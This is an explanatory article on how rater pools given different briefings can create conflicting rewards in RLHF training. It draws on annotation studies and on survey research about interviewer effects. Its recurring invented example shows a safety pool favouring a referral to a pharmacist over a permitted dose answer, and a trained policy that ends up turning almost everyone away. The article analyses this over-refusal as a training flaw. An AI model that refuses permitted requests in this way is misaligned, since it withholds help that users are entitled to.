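# Differently briefed rater pools as a source of conflicting rewards in AI training

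## How raters' judgements become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer pays raters to compare answers, trains a second model on those comparisons so that it can score any answer, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is still a standard part of building a chat assistant, alongside several newer training methods. Developers can divide the rating work among groups with different instructions, for example one that judges how helpful answers are and one that judges how safe they are. When those instructions conflict, the groups can reward opposite behaviour on the same question.

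Suppose a user asks an assistant for the maximum safe daily dose of a common painkiller. Response X gives the dose, with warnings. Response Y only says to ask a pharmacist. The developer wants X. It uses two rater pools, which are groups of people or AI graders who judge responses under a shared set of instructions and training. Under the helpfulness pool's instructions, X is the right kind of answer. The safety pool's instructions don't cover medicines, and its raters, who spend their days looking for danger, tend to prefer Y. The example and its numbers below are invented, but the pipeline is the usual one.

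### From briefing to label

The process starts with the briefing, which is everything the developer tells a pool about how to judge: written guidelines, worked examples, practice with feedback, and answers to questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert keeps up to date, describes how this works when a developer buys its data from an outside company. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first weeks are partly spent on calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Because the briefing keeps growing during the work, two pools that start with compatible instructions could still come to judge differently if one asks a question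 and nobody passes the answer to the other.

The fault is plainer in the painkiller case, where whoever wrote the briefing left out medicines. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that thin instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to apply. They might follow company policy, their own sense of what is harmful, or what they take the community to believe, and the labels become a mixture of all these. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little, though he bases the suggestion on published instructions, not an experiment. A safety rater comparing X and Y faces the same uncertainty. The briefing neither forbids nor recommends X, and Y feels like the answer that won't get anyone into trouble.

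The rater's choice becomes a preference label, a record of which of two responses to the same prompt the rater judged better. Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer the chosen response, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the answer to a win or loss before training. The label usually omits the rater's reason too. The judgement is also only relative, so a rater may prefer a wrong response if the other one looked worse.

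Where several raters judge the same pair, the developer also has to decide what to do with their disagreement. Suppose 80% of the safety pool prefers Y. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, Y wins nearly every time, and the fifth of the pool that sided with the developer drops out of the data. If it keeps every vote, the split survives. I

t is the second arrangement that the figures below assume.

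### From label to score

A reward model is a model trained on raters' labels to give any response a numerical score. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number. To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers rely on an assumption about how choices arise, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

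Here P(X over Y) is the chance that a rater prefers X to Y, r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The difference r(X) − r(Y) is the margin. A margin of zero gives a chance of one half, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 2.2 90%. Training uses the formula to fit scores to the raters' choices. For each label, the reward model's current scores imply a probability for the choice the rater made, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data.

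Suppose the two pools' judgements train separate reward models. If 90% of helpfulness raters choose X, the first model should learn a margin of about +2.2. If only 20% of safety raters do, the second should learn about −1.4. No real reward model is trained on one pair often enough to learn its margin this way. It extrapolates from raters' choices on many similar prompts, so the safety model's margin on painkillers would come from medicine questions in general, and perhaps from other questions that resemble them. An omission in a briefing can therefore affect prompts that no rater ever saw.

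Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. If the model added 5 to every score, its predicted choices would stay the same, and the labels would fit both versions equally well. A score of 3 from the helpfulness model therefore can't be compared with a score of 3 from the safety model. The developer still needs a single number to train on, so they use a combination rule, a formula that turns the scores of several reward models into one reward. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum, and its weights determine whether X or Y scores higher in the painkiller case.

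### From score to behaviour

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that will talk to users. The policy writes responses, the combined reward scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a further constraint, this process goes wrong because a reward model only approximates what the developer wants, and the policy can find odd responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and maximise the average reward minus b times the drift, where b sets the strength of the penalty.

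This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. The policy that training aims at gives each response a probability as follows:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / b)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the products by a constant makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to one. The starting probability is how likely the model was to write that response before this stage of training, and the reward is the combined score. The smaller b is, the further the policy can move from where it started towards responses with higher rewards.

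For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels, and the odds of X against Y become the starting odds times exp((reward of X − reward of Y) / b). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either. If the developer used the helpfulness model alone and set b to 1, the odds would be 9 to 1 for X, matching the raters' split. With b at 0.1, they would be 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to 1. The safety model alone, with b still at 0.1, would give odds of about a million to 1 for Y. Real training stops well short of this ideal, so such figures are unlikely to be measured in practice. But whenever b is below 1 and the starting odds are even, the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than the raters did. Four in five safety raters leaned mildly towards caution on a subject their briefing didn't cover, and a policy trained on their scores would send almost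 everyone to the pharmacist.

Some developers train without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, adjusts the policy directly on the raters' labels. Lambert stresses that this method still learns an implicit reward, which can be calculated from how far training has moved the policy's probabilities. Labels from mismatched briefings affect this implicit reward too.

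### Why the difference is hard to see

The reward model receives a prompt and a response, but not the rater's briefing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, any mood or error that influenced the choice, and the criterion the rater applied. Their main real example is a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which one part contains comparisons by helpfulness and another contains comparisons by harmlessness. Training one reward model on the merged parts makes the criterion behind each label hidden context.

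If the painkiller comparisons are merged with equal numbers of labels from each pool, X wins 55% of the time (halfway between 90% and 20%), which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a margin of 0.2. The merged reward model would therefore score X and Y as nearly equal in quality, even though most raters in each pool had a clear favourite. The small margin comes from a conflict between the pools' standards, but it looks the same as indifference among raters.

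Separate reward models avoid this averaging and keep the clash in a form that someone could find, but the usual checks can miss it. Coyne describes two usual ways of checking labels: comparing them with "gold" labels that the developer wrote, and measuring how often raters agree with each other. Two helpfulness raters picked at random would agree on the painkiller pair 82% of the time, and two safety raters 68% of the time, neither of which is alarming for this sort of work. A helpfulness rater and a safety rater would agree only 26% of the time, but nobody computes that figure if no pair goes to both pools. Gold labels may not help either, since a developer who forgot medicines when writing the safety briefing has probably also forgotten them in the safety pool's test items. Each reward model can also easily pass a test on labels held back from its own pool, because those labels come from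 raters with the same briefing as the ones it was trained on.

The two models disagree about the painkiller because the developer had already decided that X was the better answer but had told only one of the pools. Even a developer who notices the disagreement could mistake it for a genuine trade-off between helpfulness and safety and try to settle it by adjusting the weights. Such trade-offs do sometimes occur, and the developer uses two pools so that the raters in each can focus on one concern.

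Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. He also points out that nobody outside the companies can check whether a model's behaviour matches what its raters were told. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected that data.

### Human raters and AI graders now

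This still matters because human raters have been replaced in only some parts of training. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing in the examples that models learn to imitate early in training. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can often supply the reward without a rater. Preference labels, by his account, still come from both people and AI models. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the exact balance between the two in their latest models is not public. Nvidia has reported using both for its Nemotron models. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 still has a section on crowd workers, next to its account of training data. This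 is some evidence that people remain involved, but it doesn't show how much they do.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule describes human raters fairly well when they differ at random, but poorly when they differ because of their briefings. The safety pool's briefing didn't mention medicines, so collecting ten times as many labels from those raters would only measure their shared bias more precisely.

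Human judgements also influence many more preference labels than people assign themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a set of open reward models from 26 million preference pairs, far too many for people to label. Human annotators worked under a strict written protocol on a much smaller "gold" set. When a language model then labelled a new pair, the system showed it similar gold pairs, with the human verdicts, as examples to follow. Over eight rounds this produced roughly a million pairs, and reward models trained on them helped select the rest with no further human work. The final reward models used the plain Bradley–Terry objective and beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, so the human guidance evidently carried through. A gap in the human protocol would presumably carry through too, although the experiment did not test that. The team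 had its raters compare pairs instead of scoring single responses because it thought it impractical to hold humans and language models to one shared scale.

AI graders have most clearly replaced human raters where someone can write the criteria down. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses against written principles. Since late 2024 developers have gone further with rubrics, which are checklists for a single prompt that an AI grader applies item by item, often with weights. A rubric for the painkiller question might give points for stating the dose and deduct them for omitting the warnings. Human preferences can still shape the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report human annotators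 preferred above the one they rejected. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) alternates between training the rubric writer and the judge, in both cases to match the ordering in pairwise preference data.

A written rubric is a briefing that is easier to inspect than six weeks of correspondence with a vendor, but it still leaves room for interpretation. Coyne observes that in constitutional AI, the designers choose the principles, but the meaning of the words comes from the language model's earlier training. Two AI graders could disagree about X and Y much as the two human pools did if one had a rubric that asks for the dose and the other had a general instruction to avoid harm.

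## What a briefing decides and what it leaves to the rater

Two pools can disagree about the painkiller question even when the briefings contain no mistake. The developer may have wanted two opinions and asked each pool a different question, or the pools may contain people who care about different things. The briefings are inconsistent in the strict sense only if the developer meant to ask a single question and the pools read it in two ways, but the labels look the same in all three cases.

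### Three differences behind the same label

The developer intends the two pools to use different criteria. It asks one pool which response is more helpful and the other which is less likely to hurt someone. Suppose it also tells the safety pool to count small risks, such as a reader misremembering the dose. The four in five safety raters who choose Y are then doing what the developer asked. The developer can still want X overall, because it expects the helpfulness score to outweigh the safety score once it combines them. If Y comes out ahead anyway, the problem is the rule for combining the scores.

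A difference of reading is unintended. The developer has one standard in mind for something both pools must judge, but the briefings leave the pools with different ideas of it. In the painkiller example, both pools must decide whether an ordinary dose, stated with warnings, counts as harmful. The developer thinks it doesn't, but told only the helpfulness pool. The safety pool's preference for Y is therefore an error by the developer's standard, although no rater did anything wrong.

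The two pools would still differ in their values even if both had the same complete briefing. Suppose the developer recruits one pool from pharmacists and the other from people who have answered calls on a poisons helpline, and tells both that stating ordinary doses is fine. Some of the helpline workers may understand the instruction but still choose Y because they think a chatbot should not give out doses.

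In principle, a developer could separate these causes by changing only the question, only the briefing or only the people. The labels alone can't separate them, because 80% for Y gives the same margin whatever the cause. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators who work from guidelines don't normally record which guideline they applied to each item, and proposes that they should. If a safety rater chose Y and reported that no guideline applied, the developer would see immediately that the briefing didn't cover that case.

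Differences in briefings and in raters' own values can also combine. When a briefing doesn't cover a case, raters often fall back on their own values. The safety raters had to decide for themselves because their briefing had no line about medicines, and most of them decided on Y because of their habits and worries. A developer who investigated would find cautious people in the safety pool and might conclude that it had hired the wrong raters.

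### What real briefings settle

Published briefings vary widely in how much they decide for the rater. Low agreement between researchers and raters on one early project helps to explain why developers began to decide more. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Each comparison had four options, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

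Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept in much closer contact with their raters, giving them detailed instructions, feedback and an open channel for questions. The raters compared pairs of summaries, where guessing gives 50% agreement, and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. A rough way to allow for chance is to rescale agreement so that guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%. On that scale, the raters' agreement with the researchers rose from between 17% and 28% in the earlier project to 54%, while the researchers' agreement among themselves stayed at about 46%. The task had also changed, so the rise can't all be attributed to the closer briefing.

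Stiennon and colleagues also found that the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on those they had discussed. Discussion could apparently settle much of their disagreement. This fits differences in interpretation better than differences in values, though the researchers may also have deferred to one another.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. They labelled some material themselves, then checked how often candidates flagged the same items as sensitive and ranked responses in the same order. The pass mark was roughly 75% agreement. Successful candidates received training and detailed instructions,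 and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Raters chosen with a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore didn't produce a more uniform group, though it may have produced one whose judgments were closer to the researchers'. Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are applying the right standard.

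The InstructGPT raters also worked under two opposite orders of priority. The researchers told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers chose and disclosed this difference in criterion, and it could reverse the verdict on the painkiller. X should win easily under the training instructions. The evaluation instructions let a much more helpful response beat one that is slightly more harmless, except in a "high stakes domain", with medical advice among their examples. A rater who thought X even slightly riskier than Y should then normally choose Y. But the rater still has to decide whether X is riskier at all, because the same instructions explain harmlessness partly as not giving bad advice, and a correct dose with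 warnings is good advice.

The researchers first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but answering required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers wanted to test a training method, and they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They identified the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the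 data and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

The project had two tasks. In one, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Because the second task could be upsetting, Bai and colleagues often invited workers to switch to the first, so some people probably did both. If so, the two pools shared some members, who worked under different instructions in each, and the raters' values can't explain all of the difference between the pools' labels. The loose briefing still left workers room to interpret their instructions differently. A worker asked which of two responses was more harmful would have had little to go on except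 the word "harmful".

A more recent briefing leaves much less to the rater. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for more than 40,000 comparisons that two vendors collected for Nvidia. Raters first score each response from 1 to 5 on five scales. They then rank the pair mainly by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and clarity, and use length and complexity only to break ties. They can call a response "much better" only if it scores at least two points higher on helpfulness. Raters who think two responses are equally good should slightly prefer the shorter one.

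Under these rules, raters might never vote on the painkiller question. They must flag and skip requests for advice in high-risk areas, including medicine. The guidelines give two examples, a question about feeling depressed or suicidal and one about which stock to buy. But a rater could reasonably see the maximum dose of a common drug as a fact rather than advice, and rate the pair as usual. Raters could therefore disagree about whether to judge the question at all. If they all skip it, the reward model will still score X and Y whenever the question comes up in training, by extrapolating from other subjects. On those subjects the guidelines treat an "unwarranted refusal" as a flaw, which might favour X.

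Even with guidelines this detailed, the two vendors' raters answered differently. Raters at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, handled the general, scientific and programming questions and usually called one response clearly better. Raters at Translated, a translation company, handled questions in other languages and hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts, and that the prompts in other languages may have been easier because they came from an older collection of chats. But the programming prompts came from the same collection, and Scale AI's raters gave verdicts on them as strong as on their other prompts. This is some evidence for a training effect, although good and bad code may be easier to tell apart. The published data aren't enough to identify the cause, because the vendors differed in people,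 prompts and perhaps training.

The dataset's high agreement score doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they calculated it after keeping only the three closest votes on each pair and dropping any pair where even those three were far apart. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high score.

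### What the developer wants raters for

Whether a difference between pools is an error depends on what the developer wants from its raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers can overrule them freely.
- **Evidence:** raters help the designers find something out, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive.
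- **Authority:** raters settle a question because they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature. The designers then have a reason to follow them even when they disagree.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classes Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, but neither project fits its class perfectly. OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise, which sounds more like a request for evidence. Anthropic kept a chat channel with its workers, and Coyne thinks discussing hard cases there would have diluted their independent judgement. Bai and colleagues describe the channel mainly as a way to check that pay was fair and hear about problems, so its influence on the labels may have been small.

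Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a factual matter on which designers know no more than their raters, so raters should give evidence. That applies to whether the dose in X is correct. Whether an assistant should state doses at all is a policy question, and in the painkiller case the developer has already decided it and wants raters to extend that decision. A single vote between X and Y combines the two questions, since a rater could choose Y because the dose in X looked wrong or because giving any dose seemed wrong.

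Coyne thinks some roles can't be combined. Authority is inconsistent with extension, because a developer can't treat raters as independent representatives while removing the ones who disagree with it. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, because the designers' opinion may differ from the facts, unless the developer only wants raters to follow the facts or the community's standards. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

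Coyne calls the mixture of standards that thin instructions produce "fragmentation". His example is the requirement in the InstructGPT instructions that raters ensure responses are helpful, truthful and harmless. This is a little unfair, because the same instructions also explain all three words and which should usually take priority. His point still applies to the explanations, since a phrase such as "bad real-world advice" leaves open whose idea of bad advice counts.

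Fragmentation occurs within one pool, but the same uncertainty could also make two pools disagree. Suppose the safety raters try to predict company policy and think the company is more cautious than it is, while the helpfulness raters choose what they would like to receive. The pools could then differ consistently over the painkiller, even if all the raters had identical values and were asked only to pick the better response.

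*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction for language datasets in general. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one belief and annotators apply it. In descriptive annotation, the project encourages annotators to give their own views, so the dataset becomes a survey of their beliefs. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one explicitly and document the choice. Prescriptive annotation is close to extension, while descriptive annotation suits a developer who wants evidence of a community's views or wants to give raters authority.

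Differences in raters' values are therefore useful information in a descriptive project but a nuisance in a prescriptive one. The painkiller developer has accidentally run both kinds of project. Its helpfulness raters apply a rule about medicines, but its safety raters have no such rule, so their labels on this subject amount to a survey of their own opinions. The developer then treats those labels as if they reflected its policy.

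### How much room raters have

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much freedom raters have to judge which responses are better, and how they use it. They call this freedom alignment discretion. Given a list of principles, any pair of responses falls into one of three cases. There is consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either.

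One of Buyl and colleagues' examples of conflict resembles the painkiller case. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. If a briefing contained both principles, raters would have to choose between X and Y, and the label would show which principle they put first. The safety pool's briefing doesn't cover medicines, so it is closer to indifference, where they describe discretion as unconstrained because no known principle can explain the choice.

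The study used two public datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers took 21 from an earlier project on public input into AI rules and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which response each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of response pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

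Even when the principles agreed on a response, raters chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than the evidence. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and GPT-4o's reading of them may have differed from what the raters or the developers had in mind. GPT-4o's preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus also came from GPT-4o's judgments, so this only shows that they were consistent. Anthropic had left its workers to decide what counted as harmful, so a thoughtful worker with a different idea of harm would look as arbitrary as a careless one.

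Buyl and colleagues worked out which principles raters put first when principles conflicted. They fitted a weight for each principle to the raters' choices, as the Bradley–Terry model fits scores to responses. Anthropic's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected of raters whose task was about harm.

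The researchers used the weights to compare raters with models. They measured the share of pairs of principles that two judges ranked in opposite orders, which is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for unrelated ones. The reward models they trained on each dataset differed from its raters by 14–21%. The language models they then trained with those reward models differed from the raters by 44–71%, about as much as before that training. The raters' priorities therefore seem to have influenced the reward models but not the language models. However, the researchers measured the two kinds of model differently. They compared a reward model's scores for the two responses, but asked each language model in a prompt which response was better. Training might change what a language model writes without changing how it answers such a question, so the raters' priorities may still have affected the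 model's own responses.

The PKU-SafeRLHF labels also give some idea of how much the rating criterion matters. The priorities behind the helpfulness labels differed from those behind the overall preferences by 26%, and the priorities behind the safety labels differed by 32%. Changing the criterion reordered the principles more than training a reward model on the labels did.

### Disagreement within a single pool

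A developer comparing two pools also needs to know how much raters disagree when they work on the same project. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. Raters preferred different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where every preference was slight or a tie. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, by hand. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

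| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

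Zhang and colleagues call the first row "task underspecification". In about a fifth of disagreements, the two responses reflected different but valid interpretations of the user's request, such as an instruction to pretend to be a database server. The taxonomy has no row for ambiguity in the raters' briefing, so it can't show how much disagreement a better briefing would remove.

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. Length is the largest category in both datasets. A briefing can settle how raters should treat length, even though it seems to be a matter of taste. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, length should usually make no difference, and the shorter response should win an overall tie. Raters who followed these guidelines would have much less reason to disagree about length, whatever their own preferences. Some disagreements that appear in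 the table as differences of values may therefore come from questions the briefing left open.

This ordinary disagreement is also hard to detect from a reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on every individual vote. For MultiPref, the model gave its preferred response an average probability of 66% where raters had split and 67% where they had agreed. The figures for HelpSteer2 were 68% and 72%. In the simple painkiller calculation, a split among raters produces a smaller margin, but a real reward model generalises from many different pairs and may lose that information. A developer therefore can't find contested questions just by looking for small margins. Reward models that predicted a range of possible scores were somewhat better at finding them, but still not good.

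### Why leave raters any discretion?

Adding rules to a briefing won't remove the need for judgement. Buyl and colleagues say that more principles leave fewer cases uncovered but will probably create more conflicts, while narrower principles reduce the conflicts but may leave more cases uncovered. Drawing on legal theory, they conclude that any system of rules for complicated situations requires discretion. They object that developers neither guide this discretion nor keep track of it.

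Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes the argument through hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. A general principle doesn't determine which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read its own words or how much weight it should have against other principles. Someone has to decide these things in each case, and adding principles only gives them more to interpret. Razeghi therefore wants developers to make the judgements traceable, for example by recording why one principle overrode another. The philosophical argument doesn't need the figures from Buyl and colleagues, but the claim that such cases are common in real data does, and those figures depend on GPT-4o's reading of the principles.

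Developers may also want raters to have discretion for its own sake. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. A developer who could write a rule for every case would have little need for human raters. Coyne goes further on politically controversial questions. He thinks developers should seek binding input from the public on these and not just extend their own views.

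These are good reasons to leave some questions to raters, but they don't justify accidentally leaving a question open for one pool and answering it for another. If the developer had no view about stating doses, it could leave the question open in both briefings, and the safety pool's preference for Y would be worth knowing. In the painkiller case, the developer had a view and wanted both pools to apply it.

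Many real cases probably fall in between. A developer may not have thought about medicines until a rater asks. Before that, neither pool has a standard to misread, and any disagreement between them is a reason to set one. If the developer answers only the pool that asked, the two briefings become inconsistent, and the earlier labels from both pools stay in the training data.

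## What survey research found about differently trained interviewers

Survey organisations dealt with inconsistent briefings long before AI developers did. They send many interviewers to ask the same questions, and they want the answers to depend on the respondent rather than the interviewer. The interviewer effect is the part of the variation in answers that comes from who asked the questions and how they asked them. Researchers have measured it since at least the early 1960s, and have also run experiments in which interviewers prepared differently for the same job.

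### How an interviewer changes an answer

Many surveys use standardised interviewing, which is meant to make interviewers interchangeable. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, list the usual rules. Interviewers read every question exactly as written, follow up an unclear answer without suggesting a reply, and record what the respondent says. An interviewer who replaces "How often do you drink alcohol?" with "You don't drink much, do you?" will probably get a lower answer.

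Following up an unclear answer, which survey researchers call probing, also takes care. If a respondent says "now and then", a neutral interviewer asks what that means, while a leading one asks, "So about once a month?" Alcser, Clemens and colleagues (2016), in *Interviewer Recruitment, Selection, and Training*, recommend stock phrases for such moments and discourage even "okay", because a respondent could hear it as approval.

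Olson and colleagues report that interviewers speed up as they gain experience, which may also affect the answers they get. A rushed question leaves the respondent less time to understand it and search their memory, although some of the extra speed may come from practice and do no harm.

Interviewers also improvise when the script doesn't fit. During the 2010 US census, enumerators went off script far more often with households that spoke a language other than English. Alcser and colleagues describe enumerators who translated on the spot, changed or skipped questions, or had a child interpret. The safety raters in the painkiller example are in a similar position. Improvising can harm the data even when the interviewer means well. Researchers at the 2025 conference of the European Survey Research Association concluded that when interviewers depart from a question's instructions, probably fewer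 respondents answer factual questions correctly, and some don't give opinions they otherwise would have.

Finally, interviewers affect who takes part. Two interviewers with similar lists of people can persuade different sorts to respond, so that one ends up with older respondents than the other. Alcser and colleagues cite research showing that this can explain differences in results that seem to come from how interviewers ask questions. Raters don't recruit respondents, but they can have a similar effect by skipping items. A pool that skips the painkiller question, as the HelpSteer3 guidelines might require, supplies different data from a pool that answers it, even if both would have preferred X.

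Some interviewer effects come from the interviewer's visible characteristics rather than their behaviour. Alcser and colleagues report that in Turkey, respondents described themselves as more religious to interviewers who wore Islamic symbols. Such effects mostly appear when the topic relates to the visible characteristic. In a Nepalese health survey, matching interviewers and respondents by gender and ethnicity did not change the number of errors.

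### Rho and the design effect

To measure interviewer effects, researchers divide the variance of the answers, which is a standard measure of how spread out they are, into a part between interviewers and a part within each interviewer's own set of interviews. The intraclass correlation, written rho, is the share that lies between interviewers. University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* gives it as:

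rho = variance between interviewers / (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers)

A rho of 0 means that knowing who asked a question doesn't help predict the answer, while a rho of 1 means that each interviewer gets the same answer every time. Measured values are usually small. Olson and colleagues report a range from 0.001 to 0.20 and higher, with medians typically below 0.02. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, pooled about 300 statistics from nine telephone surveys and found an average near 0.01.

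A small rho still matters when each interviewer does a lot of interviews, because the same quirk enters the data every time. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed this as a design effect, the factor by which the clustering of answers increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho

Here m is the number of interviews per interviewer. With 50 interviews each and a rho of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the variance nearly doubles. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects, gives 35 interviews and a rho of 0.03 as typical, values that also roughly double the variance. Dividing the total number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally well. Schnell and Kreuter (2005) point out in *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects* that analysts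 who leave out this correction will understate their uncertainty.

Raters each complete far more labels than interviewers complete interviews. Suppose 20 safety raters each label 500 pairs, and the developer wants to know how often the pool chooses the more cautious response. With a rho of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. The estimate from the 10,000 labels is then about as precise as one from 911 independent labels. If the true share were 80%, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.4.

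Extra labels from the same raters hardly help. For k raters who each supply m labels, the formula for the variance of the average can be rearranged as:

variance of the average = variance of one label × (rho / k + (1 − rho) / (k × m))

The term rho / k comes from individual quirks and shrinks only when the developer hires more raters. If the 20 raters labelled 1,000 pairs each, the effective sample would grow only from 911 to 953, and it could never pass 1,000, however many pairs they labelled. If 100 raters labelled 100 pairs each, the same 10,000 labels would give an effective sample of about 3,356. The University of Michigan's survey guidelines warn that hiring more interviewers can increase the variance between them if it leaves less money for training and supervision.

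All of this concerns averages, but developers use preference labels to train a reward model that predicts preferences on pairs nobody has judged. It therefore doesn't follow that the model learns as if it had 911 labels. The damage depends on the rater's habit. If a rater tends to pick whichever response is on the left, and the software shuffles the sides, the habit is unrelated to the content and acts as noise. A rater who tends to pick the cautious response leaves a pattern the model can learn. The two habits could produce the same rho in a suitable measure but affect the scores quite differently. For reward models, the design effect is an analogy, which suggests that many labels from a few people may contain less independent information than they seem to.

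### Assigning cases at random

An interviewer who works in a rich suburb will record higher incomes than one who works in a poor district, even if both ask every question correctly. To separate interviewers' effects from differences among the people they interview, researchers use interpenetrated assignment, which assigns cases to interviewers at random. Each interviewer then has a similar mix of people to interview, so differences in results larger than chance would produce must come from the interviewers, including their success in persuading different people to take part.

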